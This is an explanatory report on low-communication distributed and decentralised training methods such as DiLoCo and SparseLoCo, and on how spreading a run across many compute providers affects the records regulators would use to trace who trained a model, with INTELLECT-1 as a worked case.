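# Low-communication AI training across many compute providers, and what it does to tracing who trained a model

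## What records show who trained a model?

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers from data. Sometimes a model appears without its maker's name, or a developer understates the computing power (compute) used to train it. A regulator or court may then want to establish who trained the model, where, when and with how much compute. Doing this after the fact is called tracing, and it relies on records such as bills, machine logs, sales papers and electricity readings. For large models, a single company has usually held most of the useful records because the whole run took place in its building. Newer methods can spread one run across machines that belong to several companies, countries or volunteers and are connected by ordinary internet lines, which spreads out the records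 too. How much this hurts tracing depends on what the records could prove when one company held most of them.

### How large a run is

Training starts from weights set more or less at random. The computer takes a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each next token. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how the prediction error would change if that weight moved a little. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Each round is called a step, and a large run takes many thousands of steps.

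The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For language models there is a simple estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, adding 4, because the computer has to work out two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) uses this figure, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, spells out the count. Both leave out most of the computation for attention, the part of a model that relates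 tokens to one another. In the GPT-3 paper's models, that was typically under a tenth of the total, but it grows with the length of text a model takes in at once.

A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is modest by current standards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, about 170 times as much.

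One can also estimate training compute from the machines, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached (their utilisation). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method. (In EU law, "provider" means the model's developer. In this report, a "compute provider" is whoever supplies the machines.) Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50%. At 40%, training the 10-billion-parameter model takes about 42,000 chip-hours, or about a week on 256 chips.

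An investigator needs both formulas, because the first starts from the model and the second produces a quantity that appears on a bill. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, note that the two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two for an honest developer, and would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting. An investigator who has only the model can count N from its weights but cannot get D from the file.

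### Why the chips have sat together

One H100 would need nearly five years for the run above, so developers divide the work among many chips. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. After each pass, the machines add up the gradients from all the copies so that every copy makes the same adjustment (Seferis and Fist, 2026, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*). This exchange is called synchronisation.

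Standard training across several copies of a model requires each copy to send its gradient at every step. The gradient has one number for each weight, so at two bytes per number, a copy with 10 billion weights sends about 20 gigabytes per step. Training on one trillion tokens in batches of four million takes 250,000 steps. A link of 100 gigabits a second carries 20 gigabytes in 1.6 seconds, but a 100-megabit broadband line takes about 27 minutes, which adds up to more than twelve years over the whole run. Models too big for a single chip need even more communication, because the chips must also pass intermediate results to one another during each step.

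Training has therefore taken place in a single building full of specialised cabling. These buildings are expensive to build, so many developers rent, and the rental business has consolidated into a few very large cloud companies. This made tracing easier for investigators, who had one site, one operator and usually one customer account to examine.

### What each record can prove

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues give the fullest account of the information compute providers already collect. They read the privacy policies of a sample of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The first five rows of the table below are based on their findings, and the last two cover evidence from outside the cloud.

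| Record | Who holds it | What it can prove | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity: names, payment details, tax numbers, IP addresses, login times | Compute provider | Who opened, paid for and used an account | Customers can fake much of it |
| Billing: type and number of machines, hours of use | Compute provider | When the customer had machines, and the most compute they could have delivered | No trace of what the machines computed |
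| Cluster telemetry: traffic between machines, power draw | Compute provider | That the machines worked together on one job, probably training | Customers can alter the pattern, at a likely cost in speed |
| Chip-level telemetry: load on processor cores and memory | Some compute providers | A closer count of operations | Collection varies from one company to the next |
| Code, training data, settings | The customer | Which model the run produced | Providers normally neither keep nor inspect it |
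| Chip sales and export papers | Chip makers, resellers, export authorities | Who acquired the chips | Ownership is not use |
| Electricity readings, satellite images | Utilities, satellite operators | Where a large site stands, how big it is, when it started up | Small sites blend in, and no image shows a workload |

Billing records are the hardest of these for a customer to alter. Heim and colleagues judge it very hard or impossible, since the figures come from the provider's own metering. But a bill sets only an upper limit on the computing used to train a model. The same machines over the same week could have trained one model, trained ten smaller ones, or run a finished model to answer the public's questions. Measurements from the chips themselves come closer to the true amount of work, but they also give only an upper limit, because some of the operations may have had nothing to do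 with the training run.

Telemetry, the measurements a provider keeps of its rented machines, helps tell those cases apart. Heim and colleagues expected large-scale training to show a fairly constant load, regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic with the outside internet. Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. That is encouraging, though the tests covered few kinds of hardware and used more uniform software than customers of a commercial data centre do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and that accuracy drops when a run spans several providers.

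The table has a gap in the middle because cloud companies deliberately design their services so that they cannot casually read a customer's code or data. They look only with permission, to keep a cluster healthy, or when the law requires it. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas inside a chip, might one day let a customer prove a fact about a training run without revealing the rest of it. Heim and colleagues say these techniques have not yet been validated in production.

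Outside evidence has improved since 2024, mostly on buildings and their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that public sources trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They consider satellite detection reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s. The one classifier they cite for sites below that size missed all four in its sample. Satellites can also track a site's activity over time. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured the exhaust of the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre with about 770,000 chips, and tracked the plant's ramp-up.

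None of this identifies a workload. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) doubt that satellite images can even distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. *Google Omaha* (2026), an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, shows what careful analysis of images, regulatory filings and chip data can establish. It names Google as the owner of the chips, estimates 237 megawatts of computing load, and lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as speculative. It is hard to tell from outside which division of a company uses a site that size, and much harder to tell which model was trained there. When the developer's own company also owns the data centre, as here, there are no independent landlord's records to check against the developer's, as Erben and colleagues also point out.

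Tracing a model draws on the same data as detecting a training run under way, but detection requires a provider to process telemetry continuously and decide whether to raise an alarm. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high for detection, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. An investigator who already has the model can tolerate such errors, because the classifier only has to shorten a list of suspects. Tracing fails, however, if the records have been deleted. This is a bigger problem than records being held by another company, since an investigator can still request those. Providers keep records for as long as regulations or their own business require, and after that the evidence may be gone. Heim and colleagues therefore want legislation to require retention, arguing that a developer who acts unlawfully may not keep adequate records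 of its own.

### From an unsigned model to a customer's name

Suppose an unsigned language model with 10 billion parameters appears on a file-sharing site in June, and someone uses it to cause serious harm. Suppose also that its maker rented all the computing used to train it from one cloud company.

The investigator first counts the model's weights, which gives N. The best available way to estimate total compute is to compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI does this for its database, and Erben and colleagues suggest it for regulators, but the estimate is rough. If it is right only to within a factor of ten either way, and the central estimate is 42,000 H100-hours, the true figure could be anywhere from 4,200 to 420,000.

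The investigator must next identify the provider that hosted the run. For a frontier model, this search would be short if, as Seferis and Fist assume, fewer than ten cloud companies can host such a run. Many more companies can supply 256 chips for a week. Power and satellite data would not help, because 256 H100s with their servers and cooling need about 350 kilowatts by Epoch AI's formula, far below the 10 megawatts at which a site becomes conspicuous. The investigator would have to rely on an ordinary lead, such as a tip from an employee or the address from which someone uploaded the file. Without such a lead, the investigator would have to send legal requests to one company after another, which is slow.

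Once investigators reach the right company, the search goes quickly. Billing records list every customer who had enough closely linked machines for enough hours before June. Telemetry rules out those whose machines did not behave as if they were training. The finished model, at two bytes per weight, is a file of about 20 gigabytes that had to leave the cluster at some point, and providers meter outgoing data. All these records use the same account numbers and clock, so a single database query can combine them.

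The search may narrow to three customers who each trained something of about the right size at about the right time. Linking one of them to this particular model is the weakest step, because the provider's routine records contain nothing that does so. The code, data and settings that would settle the matter belonged to the customer. If the customer left saved copies of the weights or training logs on rented storage, a court order might make them available, and a match with the published file would be close to conclusive. If the customer deleted them before leaving, the one direct link is gone, and billing data can't replace it.

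The last step, linking an account to a person, is unreliable for a different reason. Names, addresses and device details can all be false, and the account holder may be a shell company. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider verifies who its customer is, were supposed to make identification more reliable. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for US cloud companies to run these checks on foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Even without a real name, investigators can pursue the payment for the 42,000 chip-hours through banks and company registers, with methods they already use against money laundering, so a false name often leads to further inquiry. They have no comparable alternative when the link between run and model is missing.

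Even in this favourable case, the provider's routine records are strong evidence of who *could* have trained the model, but they don't prove who did. Any loss of evidence from spreading a run across providers has to be measured against this already imperfect record.

### Distributed and decentralised training

A training run can be spread beyond a single building in two ways, which public debate often confuses. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose calling a run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across data centres that are far apart, and "decentralised" if a community of many parties contributes the machines and no central organisation coordinates them. Engineers used to call any run on more than one chip "distributed", but every large run now uses more than one chip.

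Kryś and colleagues sort their examples by the number of parties and the number of places. One party, xAI, trained Grok 3 in one place. OpenAI was also a single party, but it trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, largely because the biggest runs need well over 100 megawatts and few sites can supply that much power. Many contributors in many places trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect. The researchers put a question mark instead of an example for many parties in one place.

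Fully decentralised training was still an aspiration in mid-2025. A run can use machines from all over the world and still have a centre, either a server through which all synchronisation passes or an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. Prime Intellect, for example, organised the INTELLECT-1 run. It therefore makes sense to treat "decentralised" as a matter of degree, covering runs with little central control as well as those with none.

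Both forms become much easier with training methods that need far less synchronisation, often up to 500 times less, of which DiLoCo is the best known. These methods would also help a developer split a run so that no part of it triggered a reporting rule, a practice known as compute structuring.

A company that trains across five sites has plans, contracts and logs that cover all five, so an investigator who reaches that company can find records of the whole run. The extra sites may even help, since each operator holds records that can be used to check the company's account. In a decentralised run, by contrast, each contributor may have records of only its own machines. If the run is also permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol can join without approval, there may be contributors whose names nobody recorded.

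## How can one model be trained over slow links?

Ordinary data parallelism keeps every copy of a model identical by having the copies exchange updates at every step. To train over slow links, engineers let each copy train alone for a while, accept that the copies will diverge, and then synchronize them.

### Local SGD

The simplest method of this kind is local SGD. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the plain form of the training step. In local SGD, each worker (a machine, or a group of closely linked machines, that holds one copy of the model) takes H such steps on its own data without contacting the others. The workers then average their weights and carry on from the average. For worker k of K, with weights x, gradient g and step size η:

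most steps: xₖ ← xₖ − ηgₖ

every H-th step: xₖ ← the average of (x − ηg) over all K workers

If H is 1, this is data parallelism, because averaging the weights after one step from a common starting point gives the same result as averaging the gradients. If H is the length of the whole run, the workers train K separate models and average them once at the end.

Engineers used such schemes for years without a clear theory of how large H could be. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, provided one for convex problems, where the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) has a single valley. Local SGD then makes as much progress per gradient computation as data parallelism, provided H grows no faster than √(T/Kb), where T is the number of steps and b is each worker's batch size. A run with 100 times as many steps can therefore take 10 times as many steps between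 exchanges.

The proof depends on the copies staying close together. Stich shows that the average squared distance between a copy and the mean of all copies is at most 4η²G²H², where G bounds the size of the gradients. While that distance is small, each worker computes nearly the gradient it would have computed at the mean, and averaging still cancels out noise. When H is large, the copies can be far apart, so the workers may compute gradients at very different points. The training loss of a language model is not convex, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the same trade-off shows up in practice.

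### DiLoCo, step by step

Most earlier experiments with local SGD exchanged weights at least every 20 steps, which is still too often for an internet link. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, stretched the gap to 500. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the method came from Google DeepMind. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every worker copies the shared weights, θ.
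2. Worker i trains its copy alone for H "inner" steps on its own share of the data, ending at θᵢ. It uses AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, which sets the step size for each weight from running averages of past gradients.
3. The worker subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The workers exchange pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_K)/K.
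5. An "outer" step updates the shared weights, using a technique called Nesterov momentum: m ← βm + Δ, and then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).

The third step subtracts the new weights from the old so that the result can stand in for a gradient, since optimisers move weights *against* the gradient. The quantity m carries over updates from earlier rounds, counting older ones less. With α = 1 and β = 0, the outer step is plain averaging. Douillard and colleagues found that this did poorly and settled on α = 0.7 and β = 0.9.

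Here are two rounds for a single weight and two workers, starting from a value of 1 and no momentum:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weight at the start | 1.0000 | 0.8936 |
| Worker A after H steps | 0.9000 | 0.8536 |
| Worker B after H steps | 0.9400 | 0.9136 |
| Pseudo-gradients of A and B | 0.10 and 0.06 | 0.04 and −0.02 |
| Average, Δ | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Momentum, m | 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.082 |
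| Outer step, 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9m) | 0.1064 | 0.0587 |
| New shared weight | 0.8936 | 0.8349 |

In the first round, both workers lower the weight, and the outer step moves it past their average of 0.92. In the second, one worker raises the weight and the other lowers it by nearly the same amount, so most of the movement comes from momentum. A real run does this for billions of weights. The workers don't exchange AdamW's running averages. Douillard and colleagues tried exchanging those too, but it tripled the traffic and brought no significant improvement.

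In their main experiment, the researchers first trained a model of 150 million parameters in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then trained it for another 64,000 steps each, on machines with 16 A100 chips that were not all in the same region. The researchers made the task harder by sorting the text by subject, so that each worker saw different material. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

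| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Compute | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, data parallelism | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo outperformed data parallelism with one five-hundredth of the exchanges. It was also robust to disruption. Perplexity rose by only 2.1% when the researchers randomly discarded half the pseudo-gradients. When they changed the number of workers partway through training, the final quality depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when it was available.

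These models were tiny, though, about a thousandth the size of the leading ones in 2023. DiLoCo may also have beaten data parallelism partly because the researchers tuned its outer settings but not the inner ones. *OpenDiLoCo*, a 2024 replication that trained a model across four countries, found that DiLoCo uses compute less efficiently over a small number of steps and is not always a good replacement for data parallelism.

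### How much traffic is left

Engineers can also shrink each exchange. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, did both when they trained INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters over links of 500 megabits to 4 gigabits a second. They rounded each 32-bit number in the pseudo-gradient to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits, and exchanged the result every 100 steps:

(32 / 8) × 100 = 400 times less traffic

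The saving depends on the baseline. It is 200-fold compared with data parallelism using 16-bit gradients, as in the earlier broadband example. That would still cut the example's twelve years of sending on a 100-megabit line to about 23 days.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) presents SparseLoCo, a method that leaves out most of the pseudo-gradient. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run, open to anyone, that used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model. The method divides the weights into blocks of 4,096, and each worker sends only the 64 largest values in each block. Each value takes 2 bits after rounding, and its position in the block takes another 12, because 2¹² = 4,096.

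64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits per block

896 / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

The compressed pseudo-gradient is about 146 times smaller than one sent at 32 bits per parameter. For a model with 72 billion parameters, each worker sends roughly 2 gigabytes per exchange instead of 288. Most of that data records the positions of the values, which take six times as many bits as the values themselves. In theory, a more efficient code could describe each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that codes approaching this limit added too much overhead.

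Dropping 98% of the numbers would normally ruin the training. SparseLoCo avoids this with a technique called error feedback, in which each worker keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next round:

e ← 0.95e + Δ

send the largest entries of e, then subtract them from e

A change that is too small to send this time can therefore build up until it is large enough. The store of unsent changes also replaces the outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues got poor results when they added the same selection to standard DiLoCo and kept its momentum. They suspect that the momentum kept amplifying the few large entries. Without the momentum, a 512-million-parameter model that sent about 3% of its values reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for standard DiLoCo and 2.69 for data parallelism. The choice of values also matters, since sending the same number at random gave a loss of 2.98.

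Applied to a 72-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Method | One worker sends | How often | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 32-bit | 288 GB | Every step | 288 GB |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit (as in INTELLECT-1) | 72 GB | Every 100 steps | 0.72 GB |
| SparseLoCo (as in Covenant-72B) | 2 GB | Every 30 steps | 0.07 GB |

The figure in the last row is more than 4,000 times smaller than the one in the first, but it includes only what a worker uploads. In Covenant-72B, each worker also downloaded the other workers' messages, so incoming traffic grew with the number of workers.

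### Later variants

In the original DiLoCo, the link between sites sits idle for most of a round, then carries everything at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the load by dividing the model's layers into fragments and sending them in turn. If there are two fragments and each is sent every 100 steps (H = 100), the first goes out at steps 100 and 200, the second at steps 150 and 250, and so on. Workers keep training while a fragment is in transit, then blend the result with their newer local weights. Each number sent takes only 4 bits.

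Streaming DiLoCo matched data parallelism's loss when training a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with two workers, and cut total traffic from 4,418 terabytes to 11. On a simulated link of one gigabit a second, the run would take an estimated 9 hours or just under, compared with 1,097 hours for data parallelism. In other simulations, a link of 1 to 5 gigabits a second kept the chips busy 95% of the time, whether the model had 1 billion parameters or 100 billion. Larger models did not need faster links because the computation in each step grows at least as fast as the amount of data to send.

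All the workers still had to move in step, so one failed machine could hold up the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) removed that dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared weights on ordinary processors. After every step, each worker tells the syncer how many steps and tokens it has processed. The syncer waits until a minimum number of workers (as few as one) are ready, then waits a short grace period and collects a fragment from every worker that is ready by then. It updates the fragment, giving more influence to workers that have processed more data, and sends it back.

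The Google team simulated the failures expected among 1.2 million chips. Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88% of machine time productive, compared with 58% for a form of data parallelism that could continue with fewer machines after a failure and add them back later. The finished models scored about the same. In another test, the team mixed two types of Google chip, with the slowest workers running 18% behind the fastest even before further delays were added. Waiting for every worker wasted 16% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo wasted none and reached similar scores. The largest model in these tests had 9 billion parameters.

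The syncer also receives much of the information an investigator would want, including each worker's token count. Given the model's size, that count can be converted into FLOP using C = 6ND, so a log of the workers' messages would show how much of the training each worker did. The Google team's design includes logging a run in enough detail to replay it. However, such a log exists only if the coordinator chooses to keep it, and it identifies the workers but not necessarily their owners.

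Other researchers have reduced the need for a central exchange. When all the workers average their pseudo-gradients together, the slowest link limits the speed of the exchange, and one broken connection can force a restart. In gossip methods, each worker instead averages with a single partner, chosen at random each time. One round roughly halves the expected squared distance between the copies and their mean, so the copies stay close but never match exactly.

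*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of DiLoCo on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight workers, and simulated how busy each version would keep the chips over links of 200 megabits a second. Standard DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 18.65 (lower is better) and kept the chips busy 53% of the time. Gossip, in which workers average only in pairs, raised chip use to 66% but worsened perplexity to 19.37. The best compromise combined gossip with a full average across all workers that ran in the background during training, and it reached a perplexity of 18.80 with chip use still at 66%.

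Pure gossip doesn't need a central server to collect all the updates. But partners change every round, so in a run with eight workers, each would probably exchange data with all the others within a few dozen rounds. Network logs from one site could still lead investigators to the other seven.

### What the savings cost

The longer the copies train alone, the further they drift apart and the less well averaging them works. The harm varies widely between experiments. In the 2023 DiLoCo tests, going from an exchange every 50 steps to one every 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%. In tests by Koneputugodage and colleagues, it rose from 18.65 to 28.17 when the gap went from 100 steps to 1,000. Their run lasted only about 19,000 steps, so the longer gap left just 19 exchanges. The DiLoCo test had 64 and started from a partly trained model. This fits *OpenDiLoCo*'s warning about small numbers of steps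 and suggests that long gaps suit long runs.

Adding workers also makes training less efficient. If the total batch stays the same size, each worker gets a smaller share and its steps become noisier. If each worker's batch stays the same size, the total batch grows and the model gets fewer updates from the same data. The second problem appears in the 2023 results, where one worker taking eight times as many steps reached a perplexity of 14.72, while DiLoCo's eight workers reached 15.02 with the same compute. Sarfi and colleagues increased the number of workers from 8 to 16 to 32 while keeping the amount of data fixed. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.81 to 2.87 to 2.93, while the loss with data parallelism stayed at 2.69.

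The penalty appears to shrink as models grow. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer by tuning DiLoCo and data parallelism separately at each model size. With eight copies exchanging updates every 30 steps, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than data parallelism's for a model of 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism at the larger size. These results are encouraging for large runs over a few sites, but are weaker evidence about runs with dozens of workers.

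A training run spread over slow links needs somewhat more compute than a conventional one to reach the same test scores, so tracing methods that estimate compute from scores will tend to underestimate it. The error is probably minor, given how rough such estimates already are.

Memory limits who can take part. In all the methods so far, each worker must hold a whole copy of the model, along with AdamW's two running averages for every parameter. At 4 bytes a number, that is 12 bytes per parameter, or 864 gigabytes for a 72-billion-parameter model. DiLoCo adds two more numbers per parameter, for the old shared weights and the momentum, though these can be kept in a server's ordinary memory. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Few people have that at home, so contributors to a run of this size are likely to have bought or rented the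 hardware, and those transactions tend to produce invoices.

In a DiLoCo run, every site holds the complete shared model after every exchange, which could also help with tracing. A copy that survives at any one site could tie that site to the published file. This could help with linking an account to a particular model, the weakest step in the single-provider case.

Splitting the model across sites removes the memory requirement, because each site holds only some of the layers (a stage), but it also removes that advantage. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) shows how SparseLoCo can work in this setting, with each stage compressing and exchanging its own pseudo-gradients. Smaller machines can then join, but each site must still pass its intermediate results to the next at every step, and even a site that saves everything it ever held has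 only part of the model.

### Sites with little in common

Scattered sites can train a model together over commercial internet lines, though each site still needs fast connections among its own chips. There may therefore be no private cable or joint network contract that would help someone trace one site from another.

Workers can also use different hardware. Google's mixed-chip test shows that workers of unequal speed can share a run. Douillard and colleagues had found in 2025 that Streaming DiLoCo tolerates one worker lagging by up to five steps. A coordinator can therefore combine whatever machines are available, including older ones. An investigator who looks for one large purchase of identical chips, or for several rentals of the same machine type, may miss most of the run.

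Finally, sites can join or leave during training. In one of the Google team's tests, a run with four permanent workers added up to twelve more whenever spare machines were available, and finished in 62% of the time it would otherwise have taken. INTELLECT-1 used 30 compute providers but never had more than 14 machines working at once. The start and end of a rental may therefore be poor evidence of when the training run began or finished, and a provider that hosted a worker for three days has records of only those three days of the run.

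## What records did INTELLECT-1 leave, and who held them?

Like the unsigned model in the earlier example, INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. But Prime Intellect trained it on machines from 30 contributors instead of one cloud company, and published enough about the run to show roughly what each party could know.

### How the run worked

Jaghouar and colleagues trained the model from 10 October to 22 November 2024. Each machine, or node, was a server with eight H100 chips. The run began with four nodes and grew to 14 (112 chips), in up to eight data centres across five countries in North America, Europe and Asia. Each node trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes. Then all the nodes exchanged their 8-bit pseudo-gradients. The exchange took longer when the nodes were farther apart:

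| Where the nodes were | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent training | Share of the chips' peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchanges, for comparison | None | 100% | 43.3% |
| USA | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| USA and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| USA, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The third column is 38 minutes divided by the sum of 38 minutes and the exchange time, so it ignores all other interruptions, which seem to have lengthened the run considerably. The last phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the whole run took about 93,000 steps and 930 exchanges. At 46 minutes a round, even a fully global run would have finished in 30 days, but this one took 42. Part of the difference probably came from nodes joining, because each time the others waited 30 to 60 minutes while the new node copied the model from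 one of them. Once, four of twelve nodes dropped out together and the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

The lost time would mislead an investigator who worked from bills. The published settings give a batch of 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens. If that was the batch for each node, the average number of nodes was:

10¹² / (128 × 8,192 × 93,000) ≈ 10

Ten nodes rented for 42 days come to about 81,000 chip-hours. An investigator who added up all the bills and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice the true figure of about 6 × 10²². Erben and colleagues would expect a gap of up to about that size even from an honest developer, so the bills would still be useful to an investigator who could find them all.

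### Who held what

| Holder | What it held or could see | How long the records were likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies that hosted nodes | Bills, chip load and network traffic for their own nodes | As long as each company's rules require |
| Prime Intellect | Contributors' accounts, the list of active nodes, connection speeds, training logs, checkpoints | As long as the company chose |
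| Tailscale, which ran the private network | Login, machine names, addresses, times of connections | 90 days for changes to the network's settings; uncertain for the rest |
| Hugging Face, which hosts models and data | Published files, and probably a log of who downloaded training data | Indefinitely for the files; uncertain for the log |
| The public | Dashboard, weights, checkpoints, data, code, names of contributors | Indefinitely for anything someone has copied |

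### One server among many

If 30 contributors had split ten nodes equally for 42 days, each would have provided one node for two weeks. The real shares surely varied, but this gives a rough idea of the usage a typical host had on file. When Prime Intellect (2024) opened its rental marketplace that July, it offered H100s at $1.50 to $4 an hour. At those prices, two weeks on one node cost between $4,000 and $11,000, an ordinary bill for a cloud company.

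The network traffic was more unusual, and one can estimate it. The nodes passed their updates around a ring. With N nodes, each one cuts its update into N pieces and sends a piece to the next node, which adds its own numbers and sends on the sum. After N − 1 such passes, each node holds the finished total for one piece. Another N − 1 passes carry the totals to everyone. Each pass moves 1/N of an update, so:

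data each node sends per exchange = 2 × (N − 1)/N × size of the update

*Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025) describes the networking software that Prime Intellect wrote after this run. The paper's measurements fit the formula. With 18 nodes, each node sent 2.03 gigabytes to combine updates of 1.07 gigabytes.

The exact size of the model is 10.2 billion parameters, according to its page on Hugging Face, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024). At 8 bits per parameter, an update is 10.2 gigabytes. With ten nodes:

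2 × 9/10 × 10.2 GB ≈ 18.4 GB per exchange

18.4 GB × 930 exchanges ≈ 17 TB over the whole run

The node would have received about as much as it sent. The estimate assumes that it stayed for all 42 days, there were always ten nodes, the numbers took 8 bits in both halves of the exchange, and no exchange had to restart. The number of nodes matters little, since the amount per exchange is 15 gigabytes with four nodes and 19 with 14. A node that stayed for two weeks would have sent about 6 terabytes. The estimate leaves out training data, encryption overhead and copying the model to new nodes. At 12 bytes per parameter, each copy would have added at least 120 gigabytes to one node's traffic.

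The 17 terabytes averaged only 38 megabits a second over six weeks, but the data came in bursts. In the global set-up, a node's chips would repeatedly work for 38 minutes and then wait about eight while the node sent and received data at more than 300 megabits a second each way. A classifier that looked for the steady load and quiet outside connections Heim and colleagues expected could easily miss this node. A person who knew about DiLoCo would be more likely to recognise it.

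The host's logs could also help identify the other nodes in the run. Most of a node's traffic went to the next node in the ring or came from the previous one. A background process kept measuring connection speeds between nodes and looking for the fastest ring order, so a node's neighbours could change. Over a couple of weeks, one node probably contacted most of the others. However, Tailscale relayed some connections through its own infrastructure, and for those the log might show a Tailscale address instead of the other node's. The traffic was also encrypted, so the host couldn't read the updates.

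### Records at the centre

Prime Intellect knew far more than any host, partly because it also rented out the machines. In its guide *Rent & Contribute Compute*, the company told contributors to choose the INTELLECT-1 software on its platform and deploy a node with eight H100s. The node then joined the run and appeared on a public dashboard. The guide listed contributing one's own machine as "coming soon". When the platform opened, it offered machines from 12 cloud companies. For anyone who joined this way, Prime Intellect should therefore have had records of the account, the payment and the cloud company that supplied the node.

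That arrangement might also have hidden the contributor from the cloud company hosting the machine. If Prime Intellect rented the machine and passed it on, the cloud company's know-your-customer checks would have identified Prime Intellect as the customer. Some participating organisations may have supplied machines in other ways.

During training, every node sent a short signal, called a heartbeat, to a central membership store every two seconds. The store removed any node that sent no heartbeat for six seconds, and nodes leaving on purpose sent a final message. A node that stayed for the whole run would have sent about 1.8 million heartbeats. The software only needs the latest one, so the store may have kept no history. But Jaghouar and colleagues plot the number of active nodes over the course of training and the spread of exchange times, so the team must have logged at least that data.

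Each worker also had a unique identifier, according to the training code's instructions, a copy of which survives in Ecosyste.ms' *prime*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software. An identifier like this reveals nothing about a node's owner by itself, but Prime Intellect could match it to a rental account. The hosts' bills could then confirm that the machine existed and ran when the company said it did. This check would be useful because a coordinator's logs are otherwise only its own account of what happened.

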